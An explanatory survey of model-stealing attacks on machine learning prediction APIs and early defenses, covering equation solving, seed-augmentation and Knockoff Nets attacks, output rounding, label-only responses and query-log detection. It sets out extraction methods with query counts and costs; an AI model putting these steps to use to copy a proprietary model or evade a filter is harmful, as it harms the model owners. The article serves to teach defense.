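# Early Defenses Against Model Stealing Through Prediction APIs, 2016 to 2020

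## How a prediction API gives away its model

Model extraction, also known as model stealing, means copying a machine learning model by sending it inputs and training a second model on its outputs. The attacker never sees the original model's parameters, code or training data, and needs only access to a prediction API, an online interface that takes an input and returns the model's prediction. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers showed that extraction worked against commercial services, sometimes for less than a dollar, and proposed early defenses. Most of that work concerned classifiers, especially image classifiers.

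A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, it computes ten confidence scores, one per digit, which lie between zero and one and sum to one. The class with the highest score is the label. If "7" scores 0.90 and "1" scores 0.08, the label is "7" and "1" is the next most likely digit. An API can return the label alone or all the scores. Clients have good reason to want the scores, because they can use them to accept confident predictions and send doubtful ones to a person.

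*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reviewed five machine learning services and found that four of them (Amazon, Microsoft, BigML and Google) returned confidence scores along with the label. Google and BigML also let the owner of a model charge other people for using it. The price of 1,000 queries was at least $0.50 on Google and between $0.10 and $5 on BigML. A customer who expects to make many queries can therefore save money by copying the model and using the copy for free. A spammer might copy a spam filter for a different reason, to test messages in private until one gets through. A copy can also leak information about the people whose records were in the training data.

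To extract a model, the attacker first sends inputs to the victim model (the one behind the API) and stores each input with its answer. The attacker then trains a copy on those pairs, adjusting its parameters until its scores match the victim's. The usual measure of mismatch for one input is the cross-entropy, −Σ yₖ log ŷₖ, where yₖ is the victim's score for class k and ŷₖ is the copy's. For fixed victim scores, this sum is smallest when the copy's scores are identical to them.

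Training a copy on the API's predictions is ordinary supervised learning, with the victim model in place of human annotators. It is cheap because the attacker gets labels at the API's price, whereas the owner had to collect suitable data, pay experts to label it and tune the model.

### Three ways to choose the queries

The attacks that defenders tested against differ mainly in where the inputs come from.

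Tramèr and colleagues treated each answer as an equation. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a model that separates two classes by giving each of the input's d features a weight. It computes the probability of one class as p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the input, w the list of weights and β a constant. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. The attacker knows x and p, so each answer gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries determine all of them. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most across their two-class data sets, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's price. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. A neural network has no such exact solution, so the attacker has to search for parameters that fit the answers. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced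 a copy that gave the same label as the victim on 99.96% of test inputs.

Equation solving requires confidence scores and a correct guess about the type of model. It needs no real data, since the queries can be random points in the input space, which for images look like television static, and they can be sent in a single batch. The approach scales poorly. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tested a method that Tramèr's group had designed for shallow networks, which starts from random points and then searches for inputs near the boundary between two classes. They ran it on a digit classifier with 486,011 parameters, and after 102,400 queries the copy's agreement with the victim on real digits was 6.3%.

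The second attack starts from a handful of real examples and needs only labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, proceeded as follows:

1. Collect a small seed set, for example ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the victim model for the label of every image in the set.
3. Train a copy on the labeled images.
4. For each image, compute how the copy's score for the victim's label changes as each pixel changes. Move every pixel a small fixed step up or down according to the sign of that derivative, and add the altered image to the set.
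5. Return to step 2 with a set that is now twice as large.

Six rounds of doubling turn 100 seeds into 6,400 images. Papernot's group tried this on a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy, which they had trained through the online service MetaMind. A copy built from 150 images from a standard test set reached 81.20% accuracy, while one built from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad reached 67.00%.

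Papernot and colleagues used those poor copies to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a model misclassify them. The victim misclassified up to 84.24% of them. For this purpose, a copy only has to switch between classes in roughly the same places as the victim. *D-ADD* (2025), a later paper on defenses, gives this as the reason why attacks of this family produce less accurate copies than others. Juuti's group improved the attack by tuning the training settings and pushing images toward randomly chosen classes. With about 110,000 queries against a traffic sign classifier, they raised agreement between the copy and the victim from 16.9% to 47.6%, and to 62.5% when they shifted the images' colors at random. In every variant, the queries are recognizable because they come in groups where each image is a slightly distorted version of one the client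 has already sent.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), the third attack, uses neither the arithmetic nor the seeds of the earlier attacks. The attacker sent the victim ordinary photographs picked at random from large public collections, regardless of the victim's task. A classifier of bird species would receive pictures of dogs and ladders and return bird scores for them. The attacker then took a network already trained on general photographs and trained it further on the pictures and the scores the victim returned. With 60,000 queries, the copies achieved between 0.81 and 0.96 of the victims' accuracy on four tasks: recognizing everyday objects, birds, indoor scenes and signs of eye disease. More than 90% of the bird species never appeared in the photographs sent. The attack probably works because the 200 bird scores for a picture of a dog still reveal a good deal about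 which shapes and textures the victim model responds to.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that this attack doesn't require knowing the model's architecture, its training data or even what the classes mean, although the standard version does rely on the API returning every score. The attack takes tens of thousands of queries, but these are affordable. Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial API that reports facial characteristics, this time using photographs of faces because the service returned nothing for other images. They spent $30 on queries, at a time when such services charged $1 to $2 per thousand, and the copy reached 0.76 to 0.82 times the API's performance. Each query looks like something a real customer might upload, except that its subject is odd.

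Later attackers also replaced the photographs with queries made by generative models, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that these methods need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands. Knockoff Nets has therefore stayed in use, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two extraction attacks.

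### Measuring a copy and a defense

Two numbers describe how good a copy is. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy classifies correctly. Agreement is the share on which the copy and the victim give the same label, right or wrong. An attacker who wants a free product cares about accuracy, while one who wants to find inputs the victim misclassifies cares about agreement. In one Knockoff Nets experiment that used the victim's own training images as queries, the copy's accuracy was 82.6% and the victim's was 78.8%, so the two must have disagreed on some inputs that the copy got right and the victim got wrong.

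It also matters which inputs the researchers test on. Agreement over random points in the input space says little about agreement on real images. The copy that managed 6.3% on real digits had the highest agreement on random inputs of the four attack set-ups that Juuti and colleagues compared in that experiment. (For real images they averaged a score over the classes, so that common classes would not drown out rare ones.)

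The number of queries measures how hard an attack is to carry out. Attackers try to keep it low to save money and avoid notice, and because each seed image takes effort to find. A defense makes the API less useful to honest clients. Researchers call the usefulness that remains utility, and measure it by the accuracy of the defended API's answers or by the distance between the original and returned scores, usually the sum of the absolute differences. If the model computes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the API returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the label is unchanged and the distance is 0.4. The largest possible distance is 2.

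### What an undefended model loses

*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) provides the most useful set of baselines. It reports four attacks against six undefended victims, with 50,000 queries each. At 2018 image API prices, 50,000 queries would cost $50 to $100. Three of the attacks start from seeds: Papernot's original and two variants from Juuti's group, JB-self and JB-top3, which choose the direction of each alteration differently. The fourth is Knockoff Nets with random sampling. All figures are percent accuracy on the victim's own test set.

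| Victim's data set | Victim | Seeds, original | Seeds, JB-self | Seeds, JB-top3 | Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.4 | 89.2 | 89.4 | 87.3 | 99.1 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.0 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 92.0 | 28.6 | 20.7 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 72.2 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 39.2 | 51.9 |
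| CUB200 (bird species) | 80.4 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 21.5 | 65.1 |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 80.0 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 29.5 | 74.6 |

Knockoff Nets does best in every row, though by only half a point on clothing. Its lead grows as the task gets harder, and on birds and objects the seed attacks barely copy the model. A defense that stops only the seed attacks therefore does not stop the stronger attack.

The experiments in the Knockoff Nets column somewhat favored the attacker. The copies had the same architecture as the victims, and on the four harder tasks they started from networks already trained on general photographs. The queries were also sometimes similar to the victim's data, such as the handwritten letters sent to the digit classifier. Related images evidently help, but an attacker can do without them. The queries for both objects and birds came from ImageNet, a large public photograph collection.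 Its categories cover 42% of the Caltech256 object classes, and the copy reached 0.93 of its victim's accuracy. They cover only 1% of the bird species, and that copy still reached 0.81.

### What the owner can hope for

The best outcome for the owner is prevention, meaning that no affordable number of queries yields a useful copy. This is very hard to achieve because the API has to give honest clients accurate answers, and accurate answers are also good training data for an attacker's copy.

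A more modest aim is to make stealing a model more expensive for the attacker than building one from scratch. In 2020 Orekondy and colleagues judged that earlier defenses had achieved no more than this, and only marginally. An owner can also try to detect an extraction under way and refuse or ban the client, although the attacker keeps the answers already collected. If a suspiciously similar product later appears on the market, the owner needs evidence that it is a copy. Such evidence may deter a commercial rival, but it is no use against a thief who keeps the copy private.

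There are four points at which the owner can act:

- The output format: the owner decides whether clients receive every score, a few scores, rounded scores or only the label.
- The query log: the owner can search each client's inputs for patterns that honest use would not produce, such as families of near-identical images.
- The values returned: the owner can alter the scores so that they still serve a client but mislead the training of a copy.
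- Evidence planted for later: the owner can give a few deliberately wrong answers and keep a record of them, since a copy trained on those answers will tend to repeat the mistakes.

At each of these points the owner has little information. A single query does not reveal whether its sender is an attacker, and one attacker may use many accounts. The owner does not know whether the inputs will be random noise, distorted seed examples or ordinary photographs, and a log filter that looks for one of these may miss the others. The owner also does not know the copy's architecture, and attackers have many to choose from. In the Knockoff Nets experiments, two common network designs, ResNet-34 and VGG-16, copied each other about as well as they copied themselves, and larger networks made better copies. Juuti's group found that a copy simpler than its victim agreed with it much less often, but an attacker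 can avoid this by choosing a large network.

A service can change its output format without this missing knowledge, because the same rule applies to every client and every query. Tramèr's group called omitting the confidence scores the most obvious countermeasure.

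## Choosing how much of each prediction to return

Between returning every confidence score and returning only the label, there are two common compromises. An API can round the scores, or it can return just the k highest ones, which researchers call top-k output. Suppose that a classifier of five bird species computes the scores in the first row of this table for one photograph:

| Output format | Sparrow | Finch | Wren | Warbler | Crow |
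|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 0.7314 | 0.1962 | 0.0518 | 0.0187 | 0.0019 |
| Rounded to two decimals | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.7314 | 0.1962 | – | – | – |
| Label only | yes | – | – | – | – |

Rounding scores to two decimals makes almost no difference to most clients. A client who sends every prediction below 0.90 to a human reviewer, for example, can apply nearly the same rule to rounded scores. Rounding does matter to a client who needs near certainty, because scores of 0.996 and 0.9999 both become 1.00. If the model's confidence is well founded, the first score means about one error in 250 predictions, and the second means about one in 10,000.

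Top-k output is enough for an app that shows its user a short list of suggestions, but it is less useful to someone with outside knowledge. For example, an ornithologist who knows that sparrows and finches don't live where the photograph was taken would want the scores for the other three species, which top-2 output omits.

A client who gets only the label cannot tell confident predictions from doubtful ones. Accuracy does not measure this loss, because the label is unchanged, but the distance between the original and returned scores does. If the client treats the label as a score of 1 and every other class as 0, the distance is 2(1 − p), where p is the model's score for that label. For the photograph above, it is 0.54. On tasks with many classes, Orekondy and colleagues measured a distance of about 1, plus or minus 0.5. A distance of 1 corresponds to a top score of only 0.5, so clients of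 such a model lose a lot of information when the scores are withheld.

### Rounding against equation solving

Rounding interferes most directly with equation solving. In the equation for logistic regression, ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, the left side is the log-odds of the score p. If the API rounds p, the attacker knows the log-odds only to within a range.

The width of that range depends heavily on the score. A reported 0.73 means that the true score lies between 0.725 and 0.735, which puts the log-odds between 0.97 and 1.02. A reported 0.99 means a true score between 0.985 and 0.995 and log-odds between 4.18 and 5.29, a range more than 20 times as wide. A reported 1.00 gives only a lower limit of 5.29. The range widens at high confidence because the log-odds change with the score p at a rate of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 101 when p is 0.99.

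An attacker who receives rounded scores should therefore prefer inputs near the boundary between the two classes, where p is close to 0.5. These are not hard to find, because the attacker can solve the equations roughly with random queries and then pick inputs that the resulting copy scores near 0.5. Sending more queries than there are unknowns also helps, since the rounding errors partly cancel out. The owner can widen the ranges by dropping more decimals, but each decimal kept narrows them about tenfold.

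Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding as a defense on softmax regression, the extension of logistic regression to several classes. Two commercial services already limited the digits they returned, BigML to five decimals and Amazon to 16 significant digits. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to three or two weakened it, but it still did much better than the best attack that used labels alone. This is expected, because in a two-class model a label reveals only whether w·x + β is above or below zero, while a score with two decimals usually places it within a narrow band.

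### Decision trees

A decision tree has no such equation. It puts each input through a series of tests on the input's features, such as whether a size is above 40, until the input reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and confidence score. Tramèr and colleagues realized that an attacker could therefore use the score to identify the leaf.

The attack starts with a random input, such as size 50 and color red. The attacker changes the size to 0 and then to 100, keeping the color the same. If the score changes, the tree must have tested size on the path to the original leaf, and further queries narrow down the thresholds (40 and 60 in this example). The attacker does the same for color, which reveals all the conditions for reaching that leaf, and then moves on to the new leaves found during the search.

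Rounding makes it more likely that two leaves return the same label and confidence score. When two inputs differ in one feature and reach two such leaves, the attacker sees no change and misses the test that separates them. The effect varied among the eight trees the researchers took from BigML's public gallery, six of which predicted classes and two of which predicted numbers. Rounding the confidence scores did not protect the two that predicted numbers, because each leaf returned a different number. Among the other six, the attacks on a tree for tax patterns and one for email importance kept working until the scores were rounded to two decimals. For the remaining four, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. The owner of a decision tree would have to run the attack on it to know whether rounding protects it.

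Besides scores, attackers could use BigML's answers to queries in which some features were missing. BigML returned the prediction for the point in the tree where the missing feature was needed, along with a list of the features involved. An attacker could start with an empty query and work down from the top of the tree, one layer at a time. For the tax tree, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. It also helped when many leaves shared the same label and score. A tree trained on a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. Complete queries produced a copy that agreed with it on 92.45% of test inputs, while incomplete queries produced one that agreed on all of them. A service can refuse incomplete queries, but this also turns away honest clients who don't have all the data.

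### Attacks that need only labels

Withholding the scores altogether stops equation solving and the attack on trees in the forms described above, but it doesn't stop extraction. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek had already studied attackers who get only labels. They were interested in evasion, such as getting spam past a filter, and considered it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that such an attacker knew the classifier perfectly. They gave efficient methods for reverse engineering linear classifiers, which label an input according to whether w·x + β is above or below zero, and demonstrated them on spam data.

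The method uses line search. The attacker takes one input that the victim labels as spam and one that it labels as legitimate, and queries the point halfway between them. If the victim labels the midpoint as spam, it replaces the spam input; otherwise it replaces the legitimate one. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries shrink it to about a thousandth of its original size. The resulting point is almost exactly on the boundary, where w·x + β is almost zero. This gives the attacker one linear equation. If the API had returned its score, a single query would have been enough to get one.

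With enough boundary points, an attacker can determine w and β up to a common factor. Multiplying both by the same positive number moves no input across the boundary, so the attacker can't learn anything more about a linear model from labels alone. The copy gives the right labels but may be far too confident or not confident enough. That might matter to an attacker who wants to resell the predictions, but not to one who wants to evade a filter.

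Tramèr and colleagues ran the method of Lowd and Meek on the two-class models they had previously extracted by equation solving. It took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, 50 times as many as with scores. They then tried adaptive retraining, which needs fewer queries and borrows from active learning, the study of how to choose the most useful examples to label. The attacker divides a fixed number of queries into equal rounds and sends random inputs in the first. After training a copy on the answers, the attacker looks for inputs near the copy's boundary, where the copy is least certain, and sends those in the next round. As the copy improves with each round, it helps the attacker choose better queries.

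Adaptive retraining used 827 queries on average to produce copies that agreed with the two-class models on more than 99% of tested inputs. The older method was more efficient for attackers who could make more queries and wanted a closer match. But it requires full control over the numbers that the model receives, which attackers lack when a service first converts their data into a different set of features. Adaptive retraining worked about equally well with or without this conversion.

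The table compares the average number of queries with and without scores. The last column shows the cost of the label-only attack at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

| Victim model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement with labels only | Price with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% | $0.41 |
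| Softmax regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% | $13 |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | – | 2,050 | over 99% | $1 |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.16% | $54 |

The support vector machine, another type of classifier, has no entry in the second column because it doesn't compute probabilities. For softmax regression, withholding the scores meant the attack needed 100 times as many queries, but it still cost only $13. Line search did no better than random queries on these models, possibly because the attacker had to divide the searches among several boundaries. On the neural networks, neither line search nor adaptive retraining did much better than random queries. Tramèr's group wasn't sure that extracting a network this way would be cheaper than paying to use the API as intended. They thought that an attacker with more at stake,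 such as someone trying to get past an intrusion detector, might still find label-only attacks worthwhile.

Line search and adaptive retraining also require multiple rounds of queries, because the attacker has to see each set of answers before choosing the next queries. Equation solving, by contrast, can be done in a single batch.

### Why labels are often enough to copy a deep network

Label-only output gave a large network less protection than these results might suggest. Juuti and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with 486,011 parameters, using their version of the seed attack by Papernot's group. With labels alone and 102,400 queries, about one for every five parameters, the attack reached 96% agreement on real digits. The small networks in the table took about 100 queries per parameter, and at that rate the attack would have required 48.6 million.

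The difference arises because Tramèr's group wanted agreement across the whole input space, while Juuti's group needed it only on real digits, which make up a tiny part of that space. A good classifier is also confident about most real images like those it was trained on. If it gives a picture a score of 0.98 for "7", the label "7" contains nearly all the information in the full list of scores. To train on labels, the attacker replaces the victim's scores with 1 for the label and 0 for every other class, so the cross-entropy becomes −log ŷ for the labeled class. This hardly changes the training when the victim's prediction is confident.

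Juuti and colleagues also measured how much scores improve a copy. They trained copies of the digit classifier and a traffic sign classifier on between 5 and 50 real images per class, with no synthetic queries. Training on scores instead of labels raised agreement by 0 to 3 percentage points. Using ten times as many images raised it by 23 points for digits and 29 for traffic signs.

Scores mattered more to an attacker who wanted to fool the victim. Juuti's group used the copies to craft adversarial examples and counted how many also worked on the victim. With 50 images per class, examples made from copies of the digit classifier caused the victim to give some wrong answer 48% of the time when the copies were trained on labels, and 65% when they were trained on scores. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, the success rates with labels and with scores were 16% and 20% for digits,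 and 25% and 35% for traffic signs. Withholding scores therefore offers some protection against evasion even where it does almost nothing against copying. The protection is uneven, though, because at least 91% of the traffic sign examples made the victim give some wrong answer even when the copies were trained on labels alone.

Returning only labels reduced the accuracy of Knockoff Nets copies much more on some datasets than on others. In their 2020 experiments, Orekondy and colleagues found that it lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, and by 23.4 points, the largest drop, on CUB200, which has 200 bird species. The copy of the bird classifier fell from 65.1% accuracy with full scores to about 42%, roughly half the victim's accuracy.

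They treated label-only training as a rough lower limit on what an attacker can achieve against any defense that leaves the top label correct, because an attacker can always ignore the scores, even if the owner has added noise to them.

### Why many classes change the answer

*Knockoff Nets* and later experiments show more clearly when scores are valuable. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* compared copies trained on full scores with copies trained on labels alone, for five victim models. The figures are the copies' percent accuracy on the victims' test sets.

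| Victim's task | Classes | Copy, all scores | Copy, label only | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of eye disease | 5 | 59.3 | 54.7 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 71.1 | 53.6 | 17.5 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 0.8 |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8 | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| Objects | 256 | 68.5 | 41.9 | 26.6 |

The drop was largest for the two victims with at least 200 classes, partly because the attacker's queries are spread over more classes. If 50,000 labels were divided evenly, the copy would get 5,000 examples of each class with ten classes, but only 250 with 200. The labels aren't divided evenly, and when the photographs have little to do with birds, some species may hardly ever be the top prediction. A copy trained only on labels then has almost nothing from which to learn those species. Full scores provide a number for every species with each photograph, including species that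 are never the top prediction.

There is some evidence for this within CIFAR10. In a separate experiment, the researchers sent 100,000 general photographs to the victim, which labeled relatively few of them "deer" or "horse". The copy's accuracy on horses was 79%, against the victim's 96%, and on deer it was 84%, against 95%. On automobiles the gap was only two points. That copy was trained with full scores, and without them its accuracy on the rarely assigned classes would probably be even lower.

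The other reason is that classifiers with many similar classes tend to be less certain. A bird classifier given a photograph of a dog might return a score of 0.08 for one sparrow, 0.07 for another and smaller scores for a dozen finches. An attacker who sees the full list learns much about how the victim relates those species, while one who sees only the label learns just which sparrow scored highest. Orekondy and colleagues noticed that their eye disease classifier gave confident predictions for every image. Scores from such a model add little to the label, which would help explain the small loss in the first row.

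The number of classes is clearly not the whole explanation, since the copy of the traffic sign classifier lost less than a point with 43 classes and the CIFAR10 copy lost 17.5 with ten. The CIFAR10 figure is also hard to reconcile with the 0.2 points that Orekondy's group found on the same data set. Orekondy's group sent queries from CIFAR100, whose small photographs are much like the victim's own, whereas the other team used images from ImageNet. A label for a familiar-looking picture is probably more informative than one for a picture that fits none of the classes. The attack in the table was also weaker than the one in the main experiment of *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, where a copy of the same victim reached 88.2% with full scores, compared with 71.1% here. The paper describes the loss on CIFAR10 as "low or zero", although it reports a loss of 17.5 points. The result for ten classes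 is best regarded as unsettled, but both teams found that removing scores hurts an attacker who is copying a bird classifier.

### Rounding and top-k output for deep networks

If the scores are so valuable for models with many classes, returning some of them might be a sensible compromise. Orekondy and colleagues tested this in 2018 on a victim with 256 object classes. With labels alone, the copy reached between 0.76 and 0.84 of the accuracy it had with full scores, and the gap remained at every query budget they tried. Each compromise gave most of the lost accuracy back:

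- Returning the two highest scores brought the copy to 0.91 of its original accuracy.
- Returning the five highest brought it to 0.96.
- Returning all the scores, rounded to two decimals, brought it to 0.99.

Rounding is therefore close to useless against this attack. Knockoff Nets doesn't solve for exact parameters, so it doesn't need exact scores, and an error of at most 0.005 is small compared with the ordinary noise of training. Top-k output is only a slightly better defense. With the second-highest score alone, the attacker recovered about half of what it had lost, presumably because that score shows which class came second and how close the decision was.

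This matters because large commercial services used top-k output. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reports that in 2019 the image service Clarifai returned the top 10 classes and Google Cloud Vision returned up to 20 from a list of more than 10,000. It predicts that this would make extraction less effective, which is plausible for a model with 10,000 classes, though neither team ran the experiment on one. Still, five scores out of 256 were nearly as good as all of them, and the effect depends on how much of the total probability the returned scores cover. If the top 20 usually add up to 0.95, the remaining scores would add very little for the attacker.

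### Label-only attacks after 2020

Attackers have since become better at using labels. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 attack by Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu that achieved about 93% of the victim's performance on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 using labels alone. The CIFAR100 result is more striking because that dataset has 100 classes. In Orekondy's 2020 experiments, the Knockoff Nets copy of a CIFAR100 classifier was trained on full scores and reached 72% of its victim's accuracy, although the victims and query budgets differed between the two studies.

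The 2022 attack creates its queries with a generative model. Attacks of this kind can generate images for classes that a random collection of photographs would miss, which addresses the main weakness of label-only training. They often need millions of queries, which would have cost $1,000 to $2,000 per million at 2018 prices. That is a small expense for a company that wants to avoid collecting and labeling its own data. Mei and colleagues regard label-only access as a basic protection that is still vulnerable to extraction, and they design their defense for services that return labels as well as for those that return scores.

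The experiments on image classifiers can't show how much a language model's probabilities would help an attacker. A language model chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so by the reasoning above its full probabilities should contain much more information than the chosen piece alone. But one answer may contain hundreds of these choices, and the attacker gets all of them even when the API returns only text.

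For an image classifier, the decision depends mostly on the number of classes and on what clients do with the scores. The owner of a ten-class model with confident predictions gains little by withholding scores, except some protection against evasion. The owner of a bird classifier can make a copy much worse by withholding them, but honest clients also lose information they need, since the model is often unsure. Rounding scores to two decimals has so little downside that it is worth doing for a logistic regression or a decision tree, but it makes almost no difference for a deep network. When returning only labels does work, it mainly forces the attacker to send more queries, all of which are recorded in the owner's log.

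## Detecting extraction from a client's sequence of queries

The model owner's log contains every input a client has sent and every answer the API returned, the same data an attacker would use to train a copy. The owner can use the log to estimate how much the client could have learned, or to look for query patterns that distinguish attackers from customers. Researchers had tried both approaches by 2018, first on decision trees.

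### Estimating how much a client could have learned

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed a monitor that a cloud provider of machine learning as a service (MLaaS) would run for the owners of the models it hosts. The monitor uses either of two methods to compute each client's "extraction status" as a percentage, and it warns the owner when this exceeds a limit the owner has set.

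In the first method, the monitor trains a decision tree on the client's queries and answers, as an attacker would. It then checks how well this tree sorts a validation set of labeled examples, which the owner supplies and which resembles the training data. The check uses entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of examples in class i. Entropy is 0 when all examples belong to one class and 1 when they are split evenly between two. The tree's information gain is the entropy of the whole validation set minus the average entropy within the leaves, weighted by the number of examples in each leaf. The extraction status is the gain of the client's tree as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree.

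Suppose a bank's decision tree decides on loans using income, from 0 to 100 thousand dollars, and debt, from 0 to 50 thousand. It refuses everyone with an income below 40 thousand and approves the others only if their debt is below 30 thousand. The validation set has 60 applicants who deserve approval and 40 who don't, so its entropy is 0.97. The bank's tree separates the two groups perfectly, so its information gain is the full 0.97.

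Now suppose a client's queries have revealed only the income rule. The client's tree puts 25 of the refused applicants in one leaf, where the entropy is zero. The other 75 applicants, 60 approved and 15 refused, go into a second leaf with an entropy of 0.72. The weighted average is 0.54, the gain is 0.43, and the extraction status is 44%. This tree gives the right answer for 85 of the 100 applicants, so an owner who treats the status as the copy's accuracy would set the limit too high.

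For each leaf of the owner's tree, the second method stores only the lowest and highest value of each feature among the client's queries that reached that leaf, so the monitor doesn't have to keep every query. With two features, these ranges form a rectangle. The leaf is also a rectangle, so it contains the client's smaller one and gives every point there the same answer. A client who can tell which leaf each query reached, as BigML's clients could, therefore knows the answer for the whole smaller rectangle. The table shows this for one of the bank's clients, A.

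| Leaf | Answer | Area of the leaf | A's range of incomes | A's range of debts | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 40 | Refuse | 2,000 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 50 | 800 |
| Income 40 or more, debt below 30 | Approve | 1,800 | 50 to 90 | 5 to 20 | 600 |
| Income 40 or more, debt 30 or more | Refuse | 1,200 | one query | one query | 0 |

A has covered 600 of the 1,800 units where the bank approves loans, or 33%, and 800 of the 3,200 where it refuses them, or 25%. The monitor weights each class by its share of the training data. If the bank approved 60% of its past applicants, A's status is 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 25% = 30%.

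With more features, the rectangles become boxes, and the volume shrinks quickly because the monitor multiplies more ranges together. A client who covers 90% of a leaf's range on each of 37 features gets credit for only 2% of the leaf's volume. The method also can't handle features without a numerical scale, such as color.

### Clients who work together

The monitor can also compute a joint status for a group of clients. Suppose client B has sent queries only to the approval leaf, with incomes from 45 to 60 and debts from 0 to 25. B's status is 12.5%. Together, A and B cover incomes from 45 to 90 and debts from 0 to 25, which is 62.5% of that leaf, and their joint status is 47.5%. This is more than the sum of their individual statuses because together they can also fill in the space between their queries.

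The owner doesn't know which clients are cooperating, and there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five clients out of 1,000. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore used a greedy search. The monitor starts with the client who has the highest status, then repeatedly adds whichever client raises the joint status the most until the group reaches the desired size. For five clients out of 1,000, this takes 4,990 calculations. The search can miss the most dangerous group because two clients with complementary queries may look unremarkable alone.

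The researchers tested the monitor on four decision trees that Tramèr's group had attacked on BigML, including the ones for tax patterns and steak preferences. The simulated attackers used either random queries or that group's leaf-by-leaf attack. With the leaf-by-leaf attack, the information-gain status was at first well above the copy's agreement with the victim. That attack uses its queries only to work out the boundaries of one leaf after another, while the monitor's tree learns from all of them at once. The higher figure is arguably more useful, because the attacker could train a tree on the same answers. The volume measure followed the copy's agreement more closely.

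In another test, ten simulated attackers ran the leaf-by-leaf attack at the same time. After 1,000 queries each, the volume measure gave a status of 28% for a single attacker, 51% for a group of three and 69% for a group of five.

These experiments included attackers but no honest clients, so they don't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms. Juuti and colleagues suspected that the rate might be high, since an honest client can also explore large parts of the input space. A lender that sends the bank's model 50,000 real applications will learn a lot about it without trying to. The group search makes this problem worse, because five large, unrelated customers could have a high joint status. The monitor is useful for measuring how exposed the model is, but it can't show whether anyone is stealing it.

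The preprint of *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* covers only decision trees, but the version that appeared at a security conference in 2018 also reports results for neural networks.

### Counting queries near a boundary

Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, looked for signs of the attack itself, using a method from digital watermarking, which hides a pattern in a picture or recording to prove who owns it. Someone who wants to remove the pattern can alter the picture slightly, query a watermark detector to see whether the pattern is still there, and repeat. Most of these queries fall close to the boundary between "marked" and "unmarked", so designers of watermark detectors had begun to count queries near that boundary.

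An attack on a decision tree leaves a similar trace. An attacker who searches for the bank's income threshold of 40 by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 100 will try 50, 25, 37.5, 43.75, 40.6 and so on. If the owner draws a margin from 35 to 45 around the threshold, eight of the first ten queries fall inside it, whereas the incomes of real applicants are much more spread out.

Quiring's group drew such a margin around every boundary of a tree and set its width based on the distribution of the training data. For each leaf, their detector computes the share of queries that fall inside the margin. It averages these shares over all the leaves and reports an attack if the average exceeds 0.3. They chose this threshold by cross-validation, according to a preprint of the same work, *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017). They tested the detector on five small data sets, using half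 of each to train the tree and the other half to simulate an honest client. The honest clients' average never rose above 0.2.

The next table shows the results of running the leaf-by-leaf attack and blocking the attacker at the first alarm. In the last two columns, the attacker tried to avoid detection by sending 40 random "cover" queries for every real one.

| Data set | Leaves in the tree | Queries to extract the undefended tree | Queries before the block | Leaves extracted before the block | Queries sent, with cover | Leaves extracted, with cover |
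|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% | 4,412 | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% | 15,156 | 46% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% | 8,974 | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% | 86,354 | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% | 37,406 | 11% |

(The numbers of leaves are averages over five repetitions.)

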